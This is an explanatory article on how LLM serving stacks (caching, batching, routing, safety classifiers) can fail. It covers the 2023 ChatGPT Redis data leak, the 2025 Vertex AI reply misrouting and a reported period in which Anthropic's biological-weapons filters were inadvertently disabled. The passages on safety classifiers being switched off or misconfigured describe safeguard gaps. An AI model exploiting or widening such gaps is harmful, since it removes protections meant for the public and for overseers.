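# Serving-infrastructure failures as a source of AI safety incidents

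## How one model serves many users at once

Serving-infrastructure failures are faults in the software and hardware that connect a language model to its users. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. To serve the model, a company loads the weights onto many machines and adds software that receives requests, divides up the work, stores intermediate results and checks the replies. Engineers call this software and hardware the serving stack, and it can fail even when the model works as trained. In September 2025, Google Cloud found that some replies had gone to the wrong recipients. According to its *Security bulletins*, internal proxies (servers that pass traffic between the user and the model) had mishandled one kind of web request and sent the reply to one request as the answer to a later one. The fault affected Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, among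 other models, but was not in the models.

The stack is complicated because one model has to serve many people. Each copy of a large model occupies one or more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do its arithmetic. A single user would leave those chips idle for most of a conversation while reading and typing. Providers therefore run requests from many customers or users, called tenants, on the same hardware.

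### The path of a request

When a user types a question into an application built on another company's model, the application adds its own instructions and forwards everything to the provider, which may add more. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching lists the layers: a hidden message from OpenAI, the definitions of any tools the model may call, the application developer's instructions, and then the conversation so far. The model retains nothing between requests, so the application resends the whole conversation at every turn.

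A proxy receives the request, keeps a connection open to the user, passes the request into the provider's network and later sends back the reply. Connections inside that network can carry one request after another, so the software has to match every reply to its request, and this matching failed at Google Cloud.

*Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each GPU instance hosts a copy of the model and a router, or scheduler, at the front of the cluster sends each request to one of them. Providers weigh how busy each machine is against whether it has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. OpenAI routes by current load and by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the prompt's opening tokens. Tokens are the units, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own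 cloud, says the hash typically covers the first 256 tokens.

Some clusters also send short and long requests to separate pools of machines, because a GPU wastes less work when its requests are similar in length. Zou and colleagues note that a conversation that outgrows its pool moves to another. A user who sends the same question twice may therefore get answers from different machines without being able to tell.

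On the chosen machine, a scheduler decides when to start inference for the request, which means running the trained model to produce output. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on all the text before it. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), a paper on scheduling, describes prefill as limited by how fast the chip can calculate and decode as limited by how fast it can read data from memory. Because of this difference, some operators run the two phases on separate groups of machines and copy the request's intermediate results from one group to the other.

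A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or replies and can block dangerous ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs such checks on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. In the company's own applications, a flagged request normally passes to a different Claude model, and the user is notified. For developers who call the model from their own software, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal can arrive before any output or partway through a reply, and the developer can arrange for another model to retry the request. For about an hour after a retry, the service stores a hash of the conversation's beginning and the name of the model that answered, and it sends later turns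 straight to that model, so a classifier's decision on one message can determine which model answers the next.

Checks that run on all traffic need to use little computation. The first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In its successor, a lightweight probe examines the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output) in every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic says this adds roughly 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Both versions are software separate from the model's weights, so an operator can switch them off or misconfigure them without changing the model.

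The reply then travels back through the proxy. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, distinguish two ways of sending it. The service can wait until the reply is complete, or it can stream tokens as the model produces them so that the user can start reading. Chat services mostly stream. The measure of speed that matters most to their users is the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of an answer. Most of the engineering described below aims to shorten this delay.

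### What the KV cache holds

Decode would be very slow if the model began again from the start for every token. To see why it need not, one has to look at attention, the step in which a model relates each token to those before it. In every layer the model computes three lists of numbers per token: a query, which represents what the current position is looking for; a key, which determines how well the token matches a query; and a value, which holds the information to pass on when it does match. The layer then computes

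$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf{T}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each list, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Each token's result is a weighted average of the values it attends to.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change them. The stack can therefore store them in what is called the KV cache. During prefill of a 10,000-token prompt, each layer compares about 50 million pairs of tokens. With the keys and values stored, the next token needs only about 10,000 comparisons per layer.

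Storing these keys and values takes a lot of memory. For example, a model with 80 layers that keeps 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number, needs 2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A 10,000-token prefix (say, a long set of instructions followed by a reference document) then takes about 3.3 GB. A GPU with 80 GB of memory could hold 24 such prefixes if it held nothing else, but it must also hold its share of the weights. The memory needed per token depends on the model's design. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) estimates cache size for several variants of attention, some of which save memory by having groups of attention heads (the parallel units within a layer) share keys and values. Zou and colleagues report that a single 64,000-token request takes 10 GB on Tencent's Hy3 model, roughly half as much per token as in the example.

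Early serving systems reserved a large block of memory for each request because the length of the reply was unknown, and much of that memory went unused. In 2023 the open-source engine vLLM introduced a technique borrowed from operating systems, which divides the cache into small blocks, tracks their locations in a table, and gives each request memory only as it needs it. The table also lets two requests share a block, which matters more here.

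### Prefix caching

Prefix caching, which providers often sell as prompt caching, reuses one request's KV cache for a later request that begins with the same text. If a hundred customers' requests all begin with the same 10,000 tokens, separate caches for those tokens would take about 330 GB. One shared copy takes 3.3 GB, and the machine runs the prefill for those tokens once.

The match has to be exact from the first token onward. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) explains that engines such as vLLM find a match by dividing the prompt into blocks and hashing each block's tokens together with the previous block's hash. A later request reuses stored blocks up to the first hash that differs, so changing one word near the top of a prompt prevents reuse of everything after it.

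Addagada measured the time saved by reusing a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, running a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on one GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine processed the prefix from scratch and 32.8 milliseconds when it reused the prefix. Reuse saves more work with a larger model or a longer prompt.

Prices give a rough idea of how much computation caching saves. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $8 per million ordinary input tokens, $10 to write them to the cache for five minutes and $0.20 to read them back. A developer who sends the 10,000-token prefix ten times in quick succession pays 80 cents without the cache and just under 12 cents with it. OpenAI gives a similar example at its own rates, in which ten requests cost 2.15 times as much as processing the prefix once, compared with 10 times without caching.

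Reuse on this scale matters because the way people now use models makes prompts repeat constantly. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models, gives the example of a coding agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps. Each step resends all the previous prompts and tool definitions and adds perhaps a few new lines. Zou and colleagues analysed a trace of real agent traffic and found that 80.6% of requests could reuse stored results for at least 90% of their prompt. Another 8.3% could reuse them for less than 5%, and the remaining 11% or so fell in between. The typical gap between two requests in the same session was about 21 seconds, so the stored results were usually still there when the next request came.

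All this gives operators a reason to send every turn of a conversation to the machine that holds its cache. That creates queues. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait before service is

$$W_q=\frac{1}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where μ is the number of requests a machine can complete per unit of time and ρ is the fraction of time it is busy. At 50% busy, a request waits on average as long as one request takes to serve. At 90% it waits nine times as long. Zou and colleagues replayed two hours of real traffic on a small cluster, with each session tied to one machine, and queueing made up 24.8% of the time to first token when the cluster was 29% busy and 49.4% when it was 45% busy.

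The Tencent team's remedy is to let a lightly loaded machine run the request and fetch the cache from wherever it is stored. Large systems already keep KV caches both in GPU memory, which is fast and small, and in the ordinary memory of machines throughout the cluster, which is slower and much larger. The team's scheduler decides when fetching is worthwhile. In one set-up, it raised throughput by 14.0% and cut the mean time to first token by 57.8% compared with the best earlier scheduler. These gains come from letting the whole cluster use stored pieces of users' conversations.

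The operator decides which users can share a cache. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations. Anthropic also separates the workspaces within an organisation on its own service, but on Amazon's Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the boundary is the organisation. In the open-source engines Addagada examined, the hash covers only the tokens, so any tenant's request can match any other's unless the operator adds something to keep them apart, as an optional setting in vLLM allows. Separating organisations does not separate the users of a single application, which normally reaches the provider as one customer even if it has a million users. Unless the developer separates them, those users share a cache, and a fast reply to one can hint at what another has sent, which is how the published cache-timing attacks work.

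A prefix cache should affect only how fast an answer arrives. Anthropic promises that the response is identical to the one a customer would get without caching. OpenAI says that caching does not change how the model generates output, though it adds that identical requests may produce different replies anyway. A fault in the caching software could make either statement false, and users would find it hard to notice because replies already vary.

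### Caches that store answers

Some applications go further and store finished replies. An exact-response cache returns a stored reply when a new prompt matches an old one character for character. A semantic cache also does so when the prompts are only similar in meaning. In an example from Song and colleagues, the cache matches "recommend a comedy movie" to the earlier prompt "give me suggestions for a comedy movie" and returns the stored reply without running the model. They cite tests in which GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, made responses two to ten times faster when it found a match.

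Prefix caching and semantic caching carry very different risks. After a prefix match, the model still writes a new reply to the user's own full prompt. After a semantic match, the user receives text that the model wrote for somebody else. This is harmless for film recommendations but can be harmful if the first person's prompt contained a medical history. Safety then depends on how similar two prompts must be to match and on which users share the cache.

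### Batching

Decode leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused because each step handles only one new token per request and spends most of its time fetching stored data. Batching, or processing several requests together, uses that spare capacity. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes the gain as sharing each load of the model's weights from memory across many users' tokens.

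The simplest method starts a batch of requests together and waits until the last one finishes, so a one-line answer may hold its place in the batch until a ten-page report is done. Orca, a research system, replaced this with continuous batching, in which requests enter and leave the batch between one token and the next, so the requests in a batch keep changing depending on who else is using the service. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists continuous batching among the advances that turned serving from a single run of a model into a systems engineering problem.

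When one user submits a long document, its prefill can stall every reply in progress on the same GPU until it finishes. Operators reduce these stalls by splitting long prefills into chunks and interleaving them with decode, or avoid them by running prefill on separate machines, which *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) calls disaggregation. Crowded batches are expected to slow replies, but researchers have also asked whether other users' requests can change what a reply says. Implementations prevent this less reliably than the design would suggest.

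### Three ways for the stack to fail

The public cases fall into three groups. In the first, data reaches the wrong person. The Google Cloud fault is one example, as is any bug that shows one user's history or cached text to another. This can happen even when the model answers perfectly. The harm depends on what the reply contained and who received it, and the provider may not know either.

A serving stack can also deliver a model that behaves differently from the one its developer tested. Developers evaluate a model before release on particular machines and software, but users reach it through different hardware, several routing pools and a steady flow of optimisations. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) surveys optimisations that work on the KV cache during serving without changing the model's weights or architecture. Such methods are attractive because they require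 no retraining, but for the same reason developers may not think to repeat their tests. A bug in one of these methods can degrade answers on some machines even though the weights stay the same. Infrastructure faults changed Claude's answers in 2025 and again in 2026. The labelled switch from one Claude model to another after a refusal is not a failure of this kind, because the user can see it and Anthropic intends it.

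Lastly, a safeguard may fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking, which Anthropic believed was active, along with the logging that might have exposed the gap. Anthropic's staff reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

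"Safety incident" here means any of these three kinds of failure, though that usage is disputed. Google reported its misrouted replies in a medium-severity security bulletin. Others would class misrouted replies as a privacy problem and degraded answers as a reliability problem, and reserve "safety" for dangerous behaviour by the model itself or for cases like the missing filters.

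## ChatGPT shows users other people's data, March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of a stranger's conversations instead of their own. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an explanation later that week. A bug in an open-source library had mixed up responses from a store of user records, and the language models behind ChatGPT were not involved.

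### What users could see

ChatGPT gives every conversation a title and lists the titles beside the chat. Even a short title can reveal an illness or a legal dispute. OpenAI says the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both were using ChatGPT at about the same time.

While investigating the titles, the company found that the same bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that Monday. Another user might have seen a subscriber's name, email address and payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit card. The bug never exposed full card numbers.

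The 1.2% are people whose details the service could have shown to someone else. This could happen only if, during those nine hours, another subscriber opened a subscription confirmation email sent to the wrong person or opened the page for managing a subscription. The misdirected emails contained the type and last four digits of someone else's card, and the page could show a stranger's details. OpenAI believes that very few people's data actually reached anyone else. It says both kinds of exposure could also have happened before 20 March, though it had confirmed no such case.

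The 1.2% figure covers payment details only. OpenAI's post gives no figure for the people whose chat titles were shown to strangers, and it does not limit that part of the leak to paying users. The *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later ruling by Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, nevertheless treats 1.2% of active Plus subscribers as the extent of the whole incident and counts 440 people in Italy as potentially affected. The total is probably higher if chat titles are included.

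### How one user's answer reached the next

ChatGPT's server cached user information in Redis, an open-source data store, so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. This ordinary web cache is unrelated to the KV cache that a model uses for inference. OpenAI spread the load across several Redis instances, which its Python server accessed through a library called redis-py.

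Opening a new connection for each request would be slow, so the library keeps a pool of open ones. A request borrows a connection, uses it and puts it back. The server also used Asyncio, Python's way of handling many tasks at once by working on some while others wait. With Asyncio, each connection behaves like a pair of queues, with requests going into one and answers coming out of the other. Nothing in an answer identifies the person it is for, so the library relies on order alone and assumes that the next answer to come out belongs to the request that has just gone in.

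Suppose the server asks Redis for Anna's account record and then cancels the request, perhaps because she has closed the page. Redis has already received the request and sends the record back, but no task is waiting to read it. The faulty library put the connection back into the pool anyway, with Anna's record still in it. A moment later Ben opens ChatGPT. His request borrows the same connection, asks for his record and takes the next answer in the queue, which is Anna's. By the same logic Ben's own record is now left over, and the connection can go on giving each user the previous user's data until something closes it. (The proxy fault at Google Cloud in 2025 was similar, in that leftover data on a reused connection upset the order of the replies.)

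Most of these mix-ups only caused an error. If Ben's request expected a list of conversations and received a single number, the code could not use it, so the server returned an error and Ben had to try again. Data leaked only when the leftover answer had the same data type as the one the next request expected, as when one account record arrived in place of another. The server then accepted the answer as valid and reported no error.

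The bug was rare as long as few requests ended at the wrong moment. At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that, unintentionally, caused a spike in cancelled Redis requests. Its post does not describe the change. The effect on the number of leaks is roughly proportional, because the number L in a day is about

$$L \approx N\,c\,m$$

where N is the number of requests to the cache, c is the share that the server cancels after sending them but before reading the answer, and m is the chance that the leftover answer has the type the next request expects. To take invented figures, suppose there are 100 million requests a day, the server cancels one in ten million at the wrong moment, and the types match one time in ten. That makes one leak a day, which might go unnoticed for months. If cancellations rise a thousandfold, there are a thousand leaks a day, with exactly the same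 library and the same cache. This is also why the bug would be hard to catch in testing. Web servers cancel requests all the time, and a small trial of the new server code would very likely have looked fine.

The first report recorded in the Garante's decision came from a user at 7:50 a.m., nearly seven hours after the change. OpenAI's own monitoring does not appear to have raised an alarm, which is consistent with a fault that, in its worst cases, made failed requests look successful.

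OpenAI could not have found this bug by testing GPT-4, which it had added to ChatGPT Plus that month, because the wrong data came from the part of the service that looks up accounts and lists conversations. A bank using the same library in the same way could have had the same leak.

One passage of the Garante's decision instead blames the systems that balance traffic between machines. It says errors in a few lines of code duplicated some pairs of prompts and replies and attached them to other users' queues. That would be more serious, since strangers would have received whole replies. But the Garante has redacted part of the passage, and elsewhere in the decision it attributes the incident to a bug in an open-source library. OpenAI's version is much more specific and matches what the library's developers were discussing in public. The Garante's passage is most likely a garbled description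 of the two queues.

### The repairs

OpenAI had to repair both the library and its own server. It sent the maintainers of redis-py a patch, and its post describes the bug as fixed, but the repair seems to have been messier. The engineering blog selfboot.cn (2023) describes many discussions and several attempts. A reader commenting on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* reported that the first patch was incomplete and that the problem persisted in version 4.5.3. A blog comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the selfboot.cn account. Once a program has cancelled a request partway through, it should close the connection instead of reusing it. This is simple in principle but difficult to apply everywhere in the library that a cancellation can occur.

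The more important repair was on OpenAI's side, where the company added "redundant checks" to make sure that the data returned by Redis matches the user who requested it. OpenAI has not published how these checks work. In the simplest version, each stored record would include its owner's account number, and the server would compare that number with the logged-in user's before using the record. If they differed, the server would discard the record and fetch the right one from the main database.

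A correct library would make the check unnecessary, but the check works without anyone knowing what went wrong. It would stop a leak from this bug, from an incomplete patch, or from a different fault that nobody has found yet. Before March 2023, only a chance mismatch of data types kept a leftover answer from reaching the wrong user. The library could not have done the check itself, because it moves data without identifying ChatGPT's users. The check protects only records that include an owner, and only if every piece of code that reads the cache applies it. Preventing emails from going to the wrong address requires a separate check.

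OpenAI also used software to search its logs and make sure that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several data sources to work out whom to notify. It improved its logging to detect when the fault was occurring and confirm that it had stopped. It enlarged and strengthened its Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under extreme load. OpenAI restored ChatGPT first and the chat history later, with a few hours of history missing.

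### The block and the fine in Italy

Press reports of the bug led the Garante to open an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March 2023 it issued an emergency order that temporarily restricted OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Its objections went well beyond the leak. It doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, or had properly told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and had no age check.

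On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, an age check and a public information campaign. None of the conditions concerned the cache or how the service kept users' records separate. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the seven conditions due by the end of the month. The Garante then let the service return, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

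In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December (Chiara, 2025), the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Of the fine, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, the poor information and the lack of age checks, and €5.68 million was for failing to run the 2023 campaign as ordered. Only €320,000, about 2% of the total, related to the leak.

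Even the €320,000 was for failing to report the leak, not for the leak itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a company to notify the relevant national authority of a breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI, which was about to set up its European subsidiary in Ireland, notified the Irish authority on 23 March 2023, within the time limit, and says it assumed that authority would pass the information on. But the subsidiary did not yet exist, so in the Garante's view OpenAI had to notify the authority of every country with affected users, including Italy.

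OpenAI and the Garante also disagreed about how serious the leak was. OpenAI emailed the users it thought might be affected, and said it did so voluntarily because it judged the risk to them low. The Garante at first took the emails as an admission of high risk, because the GDPR requires companies to inform individuals when the risk to them is high. In its final decision, it rated OpenAI's failure to notify it as low in severity, citing the small number of users, the ordinary nature of the data and the quick repair. OpenAI had notified the wrong regulator, but the Garante gave it some credit for having notified one.

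On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision. It had suspended the fine a year earlier, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main or single establishment in an EU country normally answers to that country's data protection authority for cross-border processing. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its formal proceedings and nearly nine months before it issued the fine.

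The Garante had argued that it kept its power over breaches already complete by that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities cooperate, that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. It also objected that the Garante's approach would force a judge to settle the nature of a breach before knowing which authority could examine it. The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to Italy.

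The Garante has since removed the decision from its website, "temporarily" according to its notice. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts it as Europe's only fine of this kind, with none now in force. In June 2026 the law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), described the Italian part of the case as closed for now and expected the Irish authority to take up the allegations. But in *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article for the European Law Blog, legal scholars doubt that Ireland can do so for conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, and suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. The failure to notify is an example of such conduct, since by the Garante's reckoning it was complete on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI set up its Irish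 company.

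## Replies delivered to the wrong customers on Google Cloud, 2025

In 2025, businesses used AI models from Google and other companies through a Google Cloud service then called Vertex AI. Google discovered on 23 September that the service's proxies were misrouting replies, and briefly described the cause on 21 October in security bulletin GCP-2025-059. Web requests that carried a particular optional header, a line of instructions sent ahead of a request's content, could put the proxy and the machines running the model out of sync on a streaming connection.

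In the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, most of the misdirected data only caused errors because it was the wrong type. Model replies are hard for a program to tell apart, so in 2025 the software probably had no reason to reject a misdirected one, and a reader had to notice the mistake. The misdirected data was account records and chat titles in 2023 and model replies in 2025.

### Which models, and for how long

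The fault affected Claude, Mistral's and AI21's models, and all the open models that Google runs as a service, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen and two models released by OpenAI. It did not affect Google's own Gemini models. Google fixed each group on a separate schedule. The last column of the table measures time from 2 p.m. Pacific time on 23 September, when GitHub, a large customer, says it reported the problem to Google.

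| Models | When Google fixed them (Pacific time) | Hours after GitHub's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 26 September, 12:45 a.m. | 59 |
| Open models run by Google | 28 September, 2:43 a.m. | 109 |
| Mistral and AI21 | 28 September, 11:00 a.m. | 117 |
| Some models that customers deployed themselves | 28 September, 7:10 p.m. | 125 |

The last group was customers who had Google run a model for them alone on Vertex AI. Their replies could still go to other customers because the fault was in proxies they shared. They were exposed if they reached their model through a public endpoint, an address that many customers share, and used one of four common ways of calling it. Customers with a private endpoint or a dedicated one, the default in Google's catalogue of models, were not affected.

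Google has published less about the scale. Its bulletin describes "a limited amount of responses" but does not give a number or the date the fault began. It also does not mention suspending the affected services during the five days of repairs. Google said it had added testing, monitoring and alerts to catch any recurrence, and that customers did not need to do anything. By September 2026, Google had changed the product's name in the bulletin but had not added any figures.

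The flaw described in the bulletin also has an entry in the international catalogue of security flaws, CVE-2025-11915. GCVE's *HTTP Desynchronisation in Vertex AI for certain third-party models* (2025) reproduces the full entry, which gives 26 September as the date of the fix for all partner models. If the bulletin's times are correct, that date is right for Claude but two days too early for Mistral and AI21.

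### GitHub's notice to Copilot customers

Most of what is known about the scale comes from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Its assistant, Copilot, lets developers choose among models from several companies. GitHub does not run Claude itself but buys it from more than one supplier, and GitHub, not the developer, chose which supplier would run the model. In March 2025 it added Google and Anthropic as suppliers of Claude Sonnet to raise usage limits and improve the service (GitHub, 2025). By August, according to GitHub, Google was one of three companies running Claude Sonnet 3.7 for Copilot and one of two running Sonnet 4.

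GitHub emailed the customers whose replies had gone to other customers. A recipient posted the text on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The email links to Google's bulletin, so GitHub must have sent it at least four weeks after the discovery.

According to the email, several Copilot users reported on 23 September that they had received replies unrelated to what they had asked. GitHub learned of this at 19:45 UTC, traced the replies to Google, and notified Google at 21:00. By 21:37 GitHub had stopped sending Copilot traffic to Google. Google wrote that it discovered the problem the same day, but did not mention GitHub. The CVE entry lists the source of the discovery as unknown, so it is unclear whether Google already knew about the problem when GitHub notified it.

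According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, the remaining suppliers could not absorb all the traffic at once when GitHub stopped using Google. Over nearly nine hours, 0.46% of requests to Sonnet 4 and 7.83% of requests to Sonnet 3.7 failed. The failure rate for Sonnet 3.7 was more than 8,000 times the rate at which replies had been going to the wrong customers. GitHub evidently thought a failed request far less serious than a misdelivered reply, which seems right, since a developer can see a failure and try again. It did not resume sending traffic to Google until 29 September, three days after the fix for Claude and about eight and a half hours after Google had repaired the last affected service.

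Customers who followed GitHub's public reports would have learned only that a supplier was having problems. The status entry did not mention misrouted replies, and GitHub's monthly availability report for September listed three other incidents but not this one (GitHub, 2025). Both track whether the service was working, and a reply sent to the wrong person counts as a success by that measure.

### Nine replies in a million

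GitHub put the exposure at 10 August to 23 September 2025, a span of 44 days. Over that time, about 0.00092% of the replies that Google served to Copilot from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 went to the wrong user. As a fraction this is

$$p=\frac{0.00092}{100}=9.2\times10^{-6}$$

or 9.2 replies per million, one in about 109,000. GitHub did not publish the total number of replies, so the number that went astray is unknown. Ten million replies would mean 92 misdeliveries, and a billion would mean 9,200.

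A rate this low still adds up for heavy users. If misdelivery struck at random, the chance that a customer who received n replies had at least one go astray would be

$$P=1-(1-p)^{n}$$

A developer who received 5,000 replies from Google's machines in those six weeks would have had a 4.5% chance of getting at least one meant for another customer. That is a lot of replies for someone typing questions, but a coding agent sends a new request at every step. A company whose staff received 500,000 replies in total would have expected 4.6 misdeliveries and had a 99% chance of at least one. The real risk was probably spread less evenly, because the fault depended on a particular kind of request, which some programs may have sent more often than others.

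The rate of 9.2 per million applies only to Copilot. Other Vertex AI customers may have had higher or lower rates. GitHub did not explain how it identified the affected prompts, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

It took 44 days for the reports to reach GitHub, or at least for GitHub to recognise them. This may be partly because an irrelevant reply from a language model does not look like a security problem. Most people would assume that the model had given a bad answer, and ask again. Ordinary testing would not have helped much either, since few tests send enough requests to trigger such a rare fault.

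### What GitHub could not find out

For each affected prompt, GitHub gave the customer the time, the program that had sent it, a request identifier and the user's ID. GitHub does not log model replies, so it could not tell customers what the reply had contained or who had received it. It does not log prompts either, so the identifiers were useful mainly to organisations that kept their own records.

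The misdelivered replies could be sensitive, because a coding assistant's reply often repeats part of the user's code, names files, or describes an unfinished product. GitHub found no sign of malicious activity, and most recipients probably deleted the stray text. But customers could not find out from GitHub whether a competitor had seen their code.

GitHub's suppliers had also promised to store little. In August 2025 GitHub had a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic, Amazon said that it did not store or log prompts and replies, and Google had exempted GitHub from the prompt logging it uses to watch for abuse. Businesses have good reason to ask for such terms. If GitHub had kept every reply from those 44 days and a thief had copied them all, the theft would have exposed about 109,000 times as many replies as the fault did. Logs would have helped to trace the misdeliveries afterwards but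 would not have prevented any of them.

On these numbers, not keeping the text looks like the better default, but an operator can still record where each reply went. If the machine running the model stamps each reply with the identifier of the request it answers, and the server that delivers the reply records that identifier beside the account that received it, the operator can use a mismatch to identify both the error and the recipient. Such a log is much less sensitive than the replies, though it still shows who used the service and when. Better still, the delivering server could compare the identifiers before passing on the reply, much as OpenAI began checking in 2023 that cached records belonged to the user who had asked for them. GitHub has not said whether it or Google does this now.

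Customers can also save samples of requests and replies, including Claude's, to a table in their own account, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*. A customer who logged 1% of its traffic would have kept only about 1% of its affected exchanges, so sampling is a poor way to investigate such a rare fault. Logging all traffic would work better, but it would create a store of text that many companies want to avoid.

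Since 2025 the balance has shifted towards retaining more prompts and replies, for reasons unrelated to misrouting. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to Copilot and warned that, unlike with other Claude models there, Anthropic would retain prompts and replies to run its safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, both on Google Cloud and on its own service. Anthropic says this is because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests.

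Those records would have partly solved GitHub's problem by showing the owner of a stray reply what it contained, provided someone looked in time. If Anthropic had deleted everything after exactly 30 days, the records available on 23 September would have reached back only to 24 August, missing the first two weeks of the exposure. Finding the recipients would have been harder, because the mix-up at Google happened after the replies left the model. A log made beside the model would show each reply correctly matched to its prompt, so investigators would also need a log from the point of delivery.

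Some customers object to the 30-day retention period. According to a post on DEV Community summarising a report in The Verge, Microsoft sold Fable 5 to Copilot customers while keeping it out of the version of Copilot its own employees use. Anthropic has responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until the end of 2026, while Anthropic introduces the scheme, GitHub is letting some large customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention (GitHub, 2026). If the scheme works as Anthropic describes it, a customer could investigate a misdelivered reply from its own records without trusting a supplier to store them, but it would still not learn who received the reply.

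### Medium or critical?

Google rated the fault "medium", with a score of 6.9 under version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, from 7.0 high, and from 9.0 critical. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11915* (2025), an entry in a security company's database, lists this score alongside a 6.4 under version 2, also medium, and a 9.1 under version 3, which is critical.

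The versions use different formulas, but that explains little of the gap. For a flaw of this kind, version 3 adds a number for how easily an attacker could exploit it, here 3.89, to a number for the damage:

$$\text{Impact}=6.42\times\left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data can be trusted) and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. The version 3 score on Tenable's page is based on high losses of confidentiality and integrity and no loss of availability, which gives 5.18 + 3.89, rounded up to 9.1. Google judged the losses of confidentiality and availability low and found no loss of integrity. The same formula then gives just over 6.4, which the rules round up to 6.5, so the disagreement is about how much harm the fault did.

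Google has a reasonable case for its low confidentiality rating. CVSS allows that rating when an attacker obtains some restricted information but cannot control which, and GitHub concluded that a malicious actor could not have triggered or steered the fault. But in its CVE entry, Google classified the fault as request smuggling, a type of attack in which someone causes such mix-ups on purpose, and scored it as easy to exploit over the internet without an account. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that an attacker could automate exploitation, although it recorded no case of anyone doing so. GitHub may have meant only that nobody could have triggered or steered the fault through Copilot.

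Google's integrity rating is harder to defend, because a customer who receives the answer to someone else's question has received wrong data. For a person this is mostly a nuisance, but a coding agent acts on the replies it gets, and a stray one might contain an instruction to change a file or run a command in the wrong project. No public evidence shows that this happened. Even so, raising integrity from none to low and keeping Google's other ratings brings the version 3 score to 7.3, which is high. The 9.1 score seems too severe for a fault that apparently leaked replies at random.

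No independent body has settled how severe the fault is. The US National Vulnerability Database has deferred the entry without assigning its own score. GitHub's advisory database lists the fault as "moderate", but according to CIRCL's *GHSA-cwmv-37m7-7829* (2025), GitHub had not reviewed that entry.

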